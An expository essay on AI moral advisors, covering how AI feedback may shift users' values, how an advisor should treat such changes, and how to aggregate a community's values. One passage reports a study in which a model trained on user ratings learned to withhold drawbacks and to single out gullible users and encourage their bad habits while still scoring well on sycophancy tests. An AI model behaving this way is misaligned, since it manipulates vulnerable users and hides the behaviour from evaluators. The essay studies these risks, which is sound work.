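At some point an advisor will describe Dana's values to her. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a description affects people's choices even when it has no basis. They told participants that an AI had assessed their morality, but there was no AI, and the researchers assigned the assessments at random. Participants then chose between pairs of kidney patients in which one had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependents.

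In a first study of 91 people, participants made ten choices, read the assessment, and faced the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In two larger studies, participants first answered some questions on which an AI could plausibly have based the assessment, then read it before making any kidney choices. The researchers also sharpened the wording, telling participants that they cared more about one feature than the other. The table shows how often participants favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy.

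| What participants read before choosing | Study of 322 people | Study of 369 people |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about life expectancy | Not tested | 60% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about dependents | Not tested | 42% |

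When the supposed AI stressed life expectancy, choices moved in the expected direction both times, but chance could explain the differences (p = 0.056 and 0.15). The assessments about dependents had no clear effect. Only the imaginary psychologists produced a shift well beyond chance. On a poster about the experiment, Chan and colleagues report as their main finding that AI feedback "can influence people's moral judgments", a stronger claim than these figures support.

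The researchers asked part of the 322-person group whether they agreed with their assessment, and 18 people disagreed with the assessment that they put life expectancy first. Those 18 later favoured life expectancy in only 19% of their choices. They may have been reacting against the assessment, or they may have known that they cared more about dependents.

Even a small effect could mislead an advisor that learns from choices it has influenced. Suppose Dana has no leaning either way and would fly half the time. The advisor tells her that she puts family first, and this raises her chance of flying by 11 percentage points, the larger of the two AI effects in the table. Over 20 decisions, she would then fly about 12 times and stay at home 8 times. The log-odds count of her flights and skipped visits would be 4 in favour of "family first", so the advisor would assign a 98% probability to a value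 that it had suggested to her.

One precaution is to collect a good number of Dana's choices before showing her any summary. The study of 91 people partly supports this, because the assessment had no effect on people who had already made ten choices. However, that study also used vaguer wording and simpler pairs of patients. The precaution is harder to follow in systems that show people an inference after every choice, since people can't correct an inference without reading it.

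### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted value judgments in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a value judgment as distorted if the conversation moves it away from what the person really values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job who starts to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value.

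A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion instead. They had a language model rate how far each user handed moral judgments over to the AI. In a mild case, a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says yes. In a severe case, a user asks for verdicts on divorce, parenting and work, and says they trust the AI's judgment more than their own.

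To separate distortion from moral learning, Sharma and colleagues told the rating model not to count conversations as distortion when the AI helped users clarify their own values, offered several perspectives, or gave them a way to think a question through. In one example, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what matters most to the user, who then works out an answer, and the conversation gets a rating of "none". But a single reply telling a student that their parents are right and that art leads to unemployment is enough for a rating of "moderate".

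The rating model also did not count cases in which the AI merely agreed with a value judgment the user had already made, so the results leave out much of the sycophancy about values in these conversations.

According to Anthropic, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, 1 in 210 a moderate potential, and 1 in 70 a mild one. Rates should be higher for a moral advisor, because many of the conversations Anthropic studied were about subjects like software. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, though this figure also includes the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't fit the user's values.

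Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in that week's sample with evidence that a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. But they could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens.

The figures also measure delegation rather than influence. A user who asks for a verdict may get the answer she would have reached alone. Conversely, the conversations in *Deflecting the Value Compass* changed participants' priorities, even though they would probably have been rated "none" because the AI offered considerations and left the decision to the participant.

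### Size, duration and awareness

The effects in these experiments would be hard to see in one person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's moral ratings often change within a week, so an advisor could not recognise a half-point shift in a single answer from Dana. Random variation tends to cancel out over many answers, but influence in a consistent direction does not, and all three models moved people towards personal concerns. If Dana consulted one before every visit, it could slightly influence each decision in that direction, even if the effect wore off every time.

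How long an effect lasts may depend on what has changed. The shift in people's general priorities faded within minutes, while the shift in their ratings of particular acts they had discussed may have lasted two weeks. Dana might likewise keep a conclusion she reached about ordinary visits long after a change in her general priorities had faded. None of these studies followed people who consulted an AI repeatedly over months, as users of an advisor would.

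It is also unclear whether people notice the influence, because both chatbot experiments relied on participants' opinions of the AI, which are a poor sign of whether it has influenced them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that how favourably people rated the AI did not reliably predict how far their priorities moved. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when the conversation contained signs, such as regret, that distortion had actually occurred.

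An advisor therefore can't judge from Dana's satisfaction whether it is influencing her. It could ask her about ordinary visits before a discussion of flying, straight after it, and again a week later. If her answer changes and then changes back, the advisor should leave her profile unchanged. If the new answer lasts, the discussion may have caused a real change, but the advisor can't tell from the timing whether it talked her into it or helped her see something she had missed.

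## Which changes in values should an advisor follow?

If Dana's new view of ordinary visits lasts, the advisor has to decide whether to base its advice on it. Following every lasting change is risky, because an advisor rewarded for satisfying the values she ends up with can succeed by changing her values to ones that are easier to satisfy. But if the advisor ignores every change, its advice will rest on values she no longer holds. Researchers have described this problem mathematically and suggested several ways to tell good changes from bad ones, but these are still theories and sketches.

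### Succeeding by changing the person

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

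The researchers call that setup unrealistic because few people would reward a chatbot for this, but a few may be enough. In another set of conversations, the model played a therapist, and only gullible or dependent users gave high ratings when it encouraged their bad habits. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sound advice. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Language models played all the users, so the study can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

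### A reward that the AI can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the general problem as a dynamic-reward decision process. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible states of the person, θ, which include values, beliefs and moods
- the actions the AI can take, a
- the probabilities of moving to each new s and θ, given the current ones and the AI's action
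- a reward function for each θ, written Rθ(s, a, s′), which scores a move from s to s′ as a person in state θ would

The standard model of a decision-making AI, a Markov decision process, has a fixed reward function. Here, an action can change θ and therefore the scores of later actions. The designer has to choose which θ to use for scoring each step, and that choice can determine what the AI does.

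Suppose an advisor speaks to someone twice. Honest advice scores 5 each time and doesn't change the person's values. Flattery scores 2 the first time, but it gives the person a taste for flattery. The second round of flattery then scores 10 by the person's new values, though it would score 1 by the original ones. By the new values, the first round of flattery would also score 10 in hindsight.

| Values used for scoring | Honest advice | Flattery |
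|---|---|---|
| Current values at each step | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Final values | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Initial values | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Values the person would have had without the AI, if these equal the initial ones | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Scoring an advisor by a person's current values rewards flattery, and scoring it by their final values rewards flattery even more, because the person's original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to using current values. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to using final values.

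The problem gets worse as the conversation gets longer, because flattery loses 3 points in the first round but gains 5 in every later one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of values, where a person who changes from one to the other can't change back. If the average long-run score after the change is higher than any the AI could achieve without it, then over a long enough period, scoring by current values always favours changing the person.

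An advisor that looked only one step ahead would choose honesty here, because honesty scores 5 and flattery scores 2. But if flattery were pleasant from the start and scored 6, the same advisor would flatter. Clickbait similarly raises engagement now and reduces trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead does not take the later loss into account.

### Why the initial values don't solve the problem

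Following a person's initial values gives the right answer in the table, but it can also lock the person into those values. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes until they turn him into a believer. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing them, it will try to convert him again.

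Judging outcomes by a person's initial values can even lead an AI to change the person. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI that judges by his initial values encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would have approved at the start.

Scoring the AI by the values a person would have had without it allows for natural change, but it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also gives the AI no credit for helping someone reach better values than they would have reached alone. A stricter version forbids the AI from affecting the person's values at all, and in most of the paper's examples, the AI can comply only by doing nothing.

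Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Suppose that in the flattery example, having no advisor scores 4 per step, or 8 in total, by either set of values. Flattery fails because it scores 3 by the initial values. Honest advice fails too if a person who has come to love flattery would score it 0. The advisor would then have to stay silent because of values that the person will never have unless the advisor flatters them.

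The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undue influence or is too cautious. It assumes that the AI knows everyone's values and how they will change, so better measurement would not remove the problem. The mathematics also can't show which changes are good. The numbers for Bob's conspiracy theories could be exactly the same as those for physiotherapy exercises that he hates at first and is later glad of, and most people would want the AI to persist with the exercises.

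An advisor that doesn't calculate rewards still has to make this choice when it decides whether to update a profile. It uses Dana's initial values if it never updates her profile, and her current values if it updates the profile after every conversation and judges its advice by the updated version.

### Two ways Dana could change her mind

Suppose Dana comes to believe that ordinary visits to her parents matter more than the emissions from the flights. This could happen in at least two ways.

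In the first, Dana's father falls seriously ill. He recovers, but she keeps visiting because she now thinks she had been treating her parents' company as something that could wait. In the second, nobody falls ill. The advisor has said only true things, but for months it has mentioned her mother's loneliness whenever Dana asked about a trip and hardly mentioned emissions unless she brought them up.

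Most people would want the advisor to follow the first change and be wary of the second. An advisor that followed Dana's initial values would reject both changes, and one that followed her current or final values would accept both. An advisor that followed the values she would have had without it would accept only the first, since her father's illness would have changed her mind anyway. But it would also have to reject changes that came from good advice. If it had told her accurately what a flight emits and she had decided to fly less, it would have to disregard her decision.

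### Would she still think so if she knew more?

Another approach is to follow informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The last step of the kidney procedure is a version of this, since it estimates what people would judge if they were informed and impartial. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider the approach a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something about the world or about what they enjoy.

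Dana may have learned something from her father's illness, such as how few visits might be left. An informed Dana would take that into account, so the advisor should follow the change. In the second case, the advisor could give Dana the facts about emissions that it had left out. If she then returned to her old view, her new one had depended on not knowing those facts.

Dana might not return to it, though. After months of hearing about her mother, she may know exactly what the flight emits and care less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this "genuine" value change. Values can also drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or change when people deliberately take up a new way of life, and the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. For example, years of complaints from her mother might have taught Dana to stop wanting weekends to herself, and that preference could be worth questioning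 even if she knew every relevant fact.

Treating the earlier and later Dana as two people and averaging their preferences would require deciding how much weight to give each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead drop preferences as the target and train AI systems to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what a person values and leaves hard choices to them. It lets the person's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, and avoids manipulating the person. Developers could train for this using people's judgments of good assistance.

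This would remove the reward for making Dana easier to satisfy. But people would still have to judge whether the one-sided advice was manipulation, and they would need to see months of conversations, because any single reply might look considerate.

### Judging how the change came about

Dana ends up with the same view in both cases, so the difference must lie in how she got there. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produced it, much as an election's fairness depends on how it was run.

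One possible test is whether the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Dana didn't start the first change, which came from her father's illness, but she could think about it afterwards, talk to friends, and decide that she was overreacting. The second change came from an advisor she chose to consult, and she could have closed the app at any time, but she had no reason to correct for a slant she didn't know about. Being able to reverse a change therefore seems to matter more than having started it, and people can only reverse a change if they know what is causing it.

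Philosophers also disagree about whether such a change is wrong when nobody intends it, as when the advisor's slant is a by-product of its training. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* treats AI-induced shifts as a problem in themselves because they can alienate people from their identity. The concern is greatest for people outside Western cultures, since language models tend to favour American values. Aboodi, whose 2025 objection the paper discusses, argues that inauthentic shifts matter only when they result from manipulation, and that the worry about authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, rich societies.

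The advisor can partly avoid this dispute. It has to decide whether Dana's new view is good evidence of what she values. A view formed after hearing mostly one side is weaker evidence, even if no one meant to mislead her.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people value, and they try to set limits on how the systems do so. They object that the rule requiring every set of values to agree would often lead the AI to do nothing. They sketch a mathematical framework with five requirements, which covers the whole path a person's values take over time. It also separates what the AI does from how designers have it present information, since either can change a person.

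The table applies the five requirements to Dana.

| Requirement | After her father's illness | After one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence: her wants, goals and values don't conflict too much | May fail for a while, because she is torn | Probably passes, because she worries less about the climate |
| Reflective endorsement: she approves of the path by her final values | Passes | Probably passes, because the advice helped form those values |
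| Bounded influence: her values stay close to where they would have been under a baseline | Passes, because the illness would have changed them anyway | Fails if the limit is strict enough |
| Accuracy: her factual beliefs don't get worse | Passes if the advisor doesn't exaggerate the danger to her father | May pass, because everything it said was true |
| Empowerment: when her values are uncertain, the advisor keeps her options open | Passes if the advisor treats her new view as provisional | Probably fails, because it kept steering her one way |

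Checking for coherence and endorsement does little to catch the one-sided advice. Endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by final values, because a sufficiently persuasive advisor can change Dana into someone who approves of it. Kanwal and Tran suggest requiring approval over a period of time instead, which would at least include Dana's views along the way.

Bounded influence separates the cases best. At each step, it measures the gap between the person's expected values and those expected under the baseline, and it limits both the size of each gap and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose the advisor lowers the weight that Dana gives the climate by 0.2 and the effect lasts a year. The weekly gaps add up to 52 × 0.2 = 10.4. Lowering the weight by 2 for three weeks adds up to only 6, though the limit on the size of each gap might rule that out. The limit on the sum therefore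 most restricts small changes that last, including anything useful that Dana learned from the advisor and kept.

The result also depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave both the baseline and the limits open. They suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, and concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. For Dana, a reasonable baseline might be a well-informed friend who mentions both her mother and the emissions. The advisor would then be allowed to change her mind as much as such a friend would. But nobody can observe what Dana would have thought after a year of talking to this friend, so the advisor would have to estimate it.

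### What the advisor can observe

The advisor can't tell from Dana's choices alone why her values changed, and Keswani and colleagues point out that the right response depends on the reason. If she changed her mind after careful thought, the advisor should give her recent choices more weight, but if her choices vary at random, it should use a method that ignores noise. People who weigh many features and answer inconsistently might still be forming a view, in which case the advisor should keep asking. Or they might find each case complex, and then the advisor could work from their current view and point out the inconsistencies.

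Regret is easier to see. In some of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users had sent messages written by the AI and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an undercount. Among conversations that already carried some risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated the AI as an authority or were strongly attached to it. If Dana starts asking the advisor's permission to visit her parents, the advisor should be slower to treat her new views as her own.

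The best evidence of the advisor's influence is its own side of the conversation. It can't know what Dana would have thought without it, but it has a record of everything it told her. A separate model could list the considerations the advisor raised over six months and count how many favoured each option. If 45 of 50 favoured visiting, the advisor would have a reason to doubt the change that it could not get from Dana's answers. An uneven count doesn't prove bias, since the facts may favour one side, and an even count could hide a difference in emphasis. But the list would let Dana see what had been influencing her, so that she could correct for it.

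The advisor could then present what it had left out and ask her again a week or two later. If she still holds her view, that is some evidence that she holds it for reasons she accepts, though the months of one-sided advice may still affect how she weighs the new information. After her father's illness, the advisor can also ask what she learned from it. Her answer would be more convincing if she gave reasons the advisor had never suggested.

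Dana could also say in advance which changes she would accept. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't explicitly represent such preferences about one's own future values, and suggest adding a way to do so. She might tell the advisor that a parent's illness may well change her mind, and that it should check with her if their conversations seem to be changing it. Advance instructions can also go out of date. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Telling the advisor to check with Dana is safer than telling it to refuse, because it leaves her free to change her mind later.

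Real changes will often have several causes. If Dana's father fell ill during the months when the advisor kept mentioning her mother's loneliness, none of this evidence could show how much each contributed to the change. The advisor could tell her that it had been one-sided, give her the considerations it had left out, and mark the new view as provisional in her profile until she had made a few decisions without its help.

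## How can an AI learn the values of a community?

So far the advisor has learned only from Dana, but other people have views about her flights too. Suppose she belongs to a climate group of 100 people who want an advisor that has learned what the group values and what its members expect of one another. Its designers could use a model of each member to predict their votes and then combine them, ask members which of their values are wiser, help them draft a shared statement, or learn norms from what members say people are allowed to do. Researchers have tried the first three methods with real participants, but safe ways to learn norms from what people say are still mostly proposals.

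### Why counting votes is not enough

Dana's group is choosing between three rules. Under rule A, members don't fly. Under rule B, they fly only to visit family. Under rule C, they decide for themselves.

| Members | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | They want as few flights as possible |
| 35 | B, C, A | They think nobody should have to give up seeing their parents |
| 25 | C, A, B | They dislike rules, but would rather have a simple ban than argue about which visits count |

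A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every member of the group has a consistent ranking. For example, when a group votes on three rules two at a time, A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever rule the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of voting cycle in the eighteenth century.

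The winner therefore depends on the voting method. If only first choices count, A wins with 40 votes. The Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and under it B wins with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85. If the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. All three methods are reasonable, so if an advisor told Dana "the group's view", its answer would depend partly on which method its designers had picked.

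Numbers can be as awkward to combine as rankings. Conitzer, in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, gives an example in which three people compare environmental harms. They say that sending a bag of rubbish to landfill is as bad as burning 2, 1 and 3 gallons of petrol respectively, and that burning a gallon is as bad as clearing 100, 300 and 200 square metres of forest. Their answers imply that a bag is as bad as clearing 200, 300 and 600 square metres. The medians are 2 gallons a bag, 200 square metres a gallon and 300 square metres a bag, which are inconsistent because 2 × 200 is 400. Conitzer's remedy is to find the consistent set of numbers closest to everyone's answers on a logarithmic scale, which here changes the 300 to 400.

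### Letting models of the members vote

In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues suggested that models of people's moral values could vote on a decision, or that an AI could use only the values everyone shares. They hoped voting would cancel out mistakes that only one person makes, but it would not correct those that most people make, such as the blind spots Delphi learned from its crowdworkers.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a voting system from the answers people gave on Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. It works in four steps:

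1. Visitors choose which of two groups the car should spare. The researchers had 18 million choices from 1.3 million people.
2. A computer fits a choice model to each visitor, with 23 features such as the number of doctors or dogs in each group and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. It averages everyone's weights into one summary model, because a car could not consult a million models in a split second.
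4. When a dilemma arises, the system picks the option to which the summary model gives the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda rule and most other common voting rules would pick this same option if the summary model describes the voters. But the model hides the problem in Dana's group instead of solving it. Its single set of weights gives each option one score, and such scores can't represent majority preferences that run in a circle. The model would pick a winner for Dana's group without showing that a majority preferred another option.

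To test the averaging, the researchers compared the summary model's decisions with a Borda vote among a sample of the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. So averaging lost little here, but the test didn't measure whether the individual models were right about the people. Visitors made only about 14 choices each. In simulations where the researchers knew the voters' true weights, the group decision was correct 84% of the time with models fitted to 30 choices per voter, and 92% with models fitted to 100. Noothigattu and colleagues also ask whether features such as gender and profession should affect who lives.

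A smaller project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), came closer to an advisor. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. The participants compared pairs of recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since the last donation. Many also wrote their own scoring rules. The 15 who finished the study chose which represented them better, the model learned from their comparisons or the one built from their rules.

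When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The software then shows a dispatcher the top twelve, with each one's score and its average rank among staff, donors, drivers and recipients. Nearly all the participants were glad that the dispatcher makes the decision. One said that a computer will never know that the people at one place love peaches and make peach pies.

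Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had. Its inequality score was 42, compared with 68 for the staff, on a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. It also favoured poorer areas, and the typical journey was slightly shorter. This was a simulation, so nobody knows how often dispatchers would have followed the advice.

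On average, the participants gave the staff 46% of the voting power, mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. They gave recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff members and eight recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about five times the weight of a recipient organisation's. The people who eat the food had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

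### When a minority keeps losing

Averaging people's weights can leave a minority with no influence on decisions. Suppose 60% of a community weighs options one way and 40% weighs them exactly the opposite way. The average has the same priorities as the majority, only weaker, so the minority loses every decision.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, treat each person's weights as an arrow whose direction shows that person's priorities. They propose the angular mean, which is the direction that minimises the sum of the squared angles to everyone's arrows, so larger groups count for more. If the two groups' arrows are 170 degrees apart, the ordinary average lies only 19 degrees from the majority's arrow, while the angular mean lies 68 degrees from it. The table shows how often each average would rank a pair of options the same way as each group, if the options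 vary equally in every direction.

| Collective weights | Agreement with the 60% | Agreement with the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 62% | 43% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for options that vary in this way, the angular mean agrees with every group at least in proportion to its size over the long run. They also tried several methods on three real datasets, including those from Moral Machine and 412 Food Rescue. People's weights were so similar that every method gave each group its share. The methods' results differed only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more. Designers should find out how much a community disagrees before deciding which average to use.

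Proportional agreement also counts every decision equally, so a minority could get its way on its 40% of decisions and still lose the ones it cares about most. And it helps only when there are many decisions. Dana's group is adopting one rule about flying, so its members can't take turns getting their way.

How people are grouped also matters. To address concerns that a single combined model would be unfair, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) trains one model for each country on the Moral Machine data and has the models vote. This lets countries with unusual views influence the result, but the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots are lost in their country's model.

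### Asking which values are wiser

Votes on options leave out people's reasons. Some of the 40 members who want a ban may care most about emissions, and others about keeping a public promise the group made. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect the values behind people's choices and ask which are wiser.

A chatbot first interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult question. It turns the answers into a values card, a short description of what matters to that person in that context. Participants then judge which of two cards describes the wiser value in the same context. Their judgments form a moral graph, in which an arrow from one card to another means that people considered the second wiser in a given context.

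In Dana's group, one card might describe sticking to a commitment even when it hurts, and another might describe being open with the group when one can't. People might judge openness wiser for a member whose parents are lonely, and the advisor would start from that judgment when it talked to Dana. If a member just wants a week in the sun, they might judge sticking to the commitment wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Many also said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. These results are encouraging, but people can like a process even if it summarises their views badly.

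A minority has a better chance here than in a vote on options, because one person's card can rise if others recognise it as wiser than their own. In the study, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although the researchers had not named anyone an expert. But a value that most people fail to understand will still lose. People also compare values in pairs, so the arrows can form a cycle, as the votes on flying did.

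### Drafting a statement together

A group can also try to state its common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for this, called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated vote selects the best draft. The members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

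The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together during the process. Successful statements included dissenting points while respecting the majority's position, according to an analysis of the wording.

This route lets even a few objectors change the text, which a vote does not. In Dana's group, the 35 members who worry about parents might get a sentence saying that nobody has to justify a family visit. However, people may accept a statement because it is vague. "Members avoid unnecessary flights" could satisfy all 100 members, but the advisor would still have to decide whether Dana's visit is necessary, which was the point in dispute.

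The convergence is also hard to interpret, because members may have learned from one another or may have settled for wording an AI suggested. An advisor that stored only the final statement would lose the evidence of which had happened. If it also kept the original opinions and criticisms, it could tell Dana who had objected and why.

### Learning norms from what people say

The simplest way for an AI to learn a community's norms is from what members tell one another. Dana's friends say "we don't fly for holidays", and her relatives say "children should be home for Christmas". The AI could record each remark, the group it came from and the situations it covers. It would have to keep doing this, because norms change and some, such as what to wear to a meeting, can't be worked out from first principles.

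Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, warns against learning everything this way. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down the same day because it was repeating abuse. A system that relies entirely on testimony learns sound moral views only if its teachers happen to hold them. Olson wants such systems to have a few basic principles as moral guard rails, such as the worth of every human being. Olson also wants them to distinguish what a population thinks people should do from what people should in fact do. If a troll says that people should hate some group, this is evidence only about what the population thinks.

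Olson also proposes a test based on research into how children tell morality from convention. Researchers would train a system on ordinary judgments, then train it again with the judgments reversed. Its judgments about conventions, such as clothing, should reverse, but it should still classify hitting someone with a bat as wrong, even if the new examples permit this in coffee shops. Olson reports no results from such a test, and takes seriously the objection that the basic principles also come from testimony, in this case from the people who program them.

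Testimony also gives more weight to people who talk more. The staff of 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee concluded that the staff end up hearing from the people who complain. A system that learned from remarks in Dana's group would learn the norms of its most talkative members and hardly reflect the quiet members who fly to see their parents. It might also record a norm that few members privately support, if everyone keeps quiet because they think the others believe in it. Anonymous questions could reveal the difference between what members expect of one another and what they privately think, and the advisor would have to report both.

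### A universal minimum with local values

All four routes could teach an advisor to help a majority mistreat a minority. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes to prevent this with a universal layer that sets a moral minimum and a local layer that learns a community's priorities within that limit.

The universal layer would come from training a language model on philosophical ethics, excluding views that morality is relative to a culture. The training would also include cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion. For example, maximising total welfare seems to permit killing one person for organs that would save five. The local layer would be trained on traditions, religious texts and professional codes, then learn from members' choices how much weight they give each consideration in different situations. A country could teach the system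 to value merit over equality, or to accept less privacy where crime is high, but not to discriminate against a religious minority.

The minimum resembles the "moral filters" of Giubilini and Savulescu, but it excludes bad arguments as well as bad conclusions. Nobody has built the system. Yaacov leaves open whether the local layer should learn from experts, ordinary people or both.

Deciding which views to exclude may be harder than the clear examples suggest. Yaacov would also exclude the view that one may not sacrifice one person to save a million, even though a major ethical tradition supports it. Many people would agree with him, but some thoughtful people reject such a sacrifice on principle, and the system would rule out their argument before any discussion. A minimum limited to basic rights would protect minorities without settling such disputes.

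### What to say when members disagree

Designers could instead ask a general-purpose language model what people think. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' verdicts match people's. They used 1,618 personal dilemmas and about 52,000 replies from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. A language model rewrote each dilemma so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. For each dilemma, they then asked each model for a verdict and a reason as many times as people had replied.

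The main measure is the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models, 28 for the best Claude models and 22 for a panel that combined ten models. The models matched people well when at least 90% of the people agreed with each other. When people were almost evenly split, the gap was about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, which often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

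Part of this pattern follows from the measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of at most 10 points when 90% or more agree, and of 40 to 50 points when 50 to 60% do. The models did somewhat better than that on the contested dilemmas. The standard instructions also asked the model to judge the behaviour as an impartial evaluator, so they didn't test whether it knew that people disagreed. Still, the results show that someone with a dilemma that divides people evenly would usually get one side's verdict, with no hint that half the forum disagreed.

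The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's. Dana might therefore get advice that focuses on her right to choose, with little about her parents.

Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model a different set of values for each answer, drawn from those people mention when discussing the same topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. But the values came from the same forum replies that the researchers used for the test, so a new community would have to supply its own. The forum's users are not typical of the public, and newer models have replaced all those in the study.

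An advisor that has good information about the community could report it to Dana in several ways:

- The majority view: "Most members would rather have a ban than an exception for families." This is short and true, but it leaves out that most members would also rather have no rule than a ban.
- The spread: "Forty members want a ban, 35 want an exception for family visits, and 25 want no rule." This shows Dana that she would have company whatever she did, though it doesn't help her decide who is right.
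- The reasons: "Some members think exceptions will swallow the rule. Others think a rule that keeps people from their parents won't last." Dana can weigh these for herself, but if she hears only the reasons, she may take a view held by three people for one held by half the group.

In most cases, the advisor would serve her best by describing both the spread of views and the reasons behind them. Formal methods of argument can also help find a position that all sides could accept. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, one sentence stating the majority view is enough, provided the advisor also mentions any serious objection from the people most affected.

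### Keeping the community's model up to date

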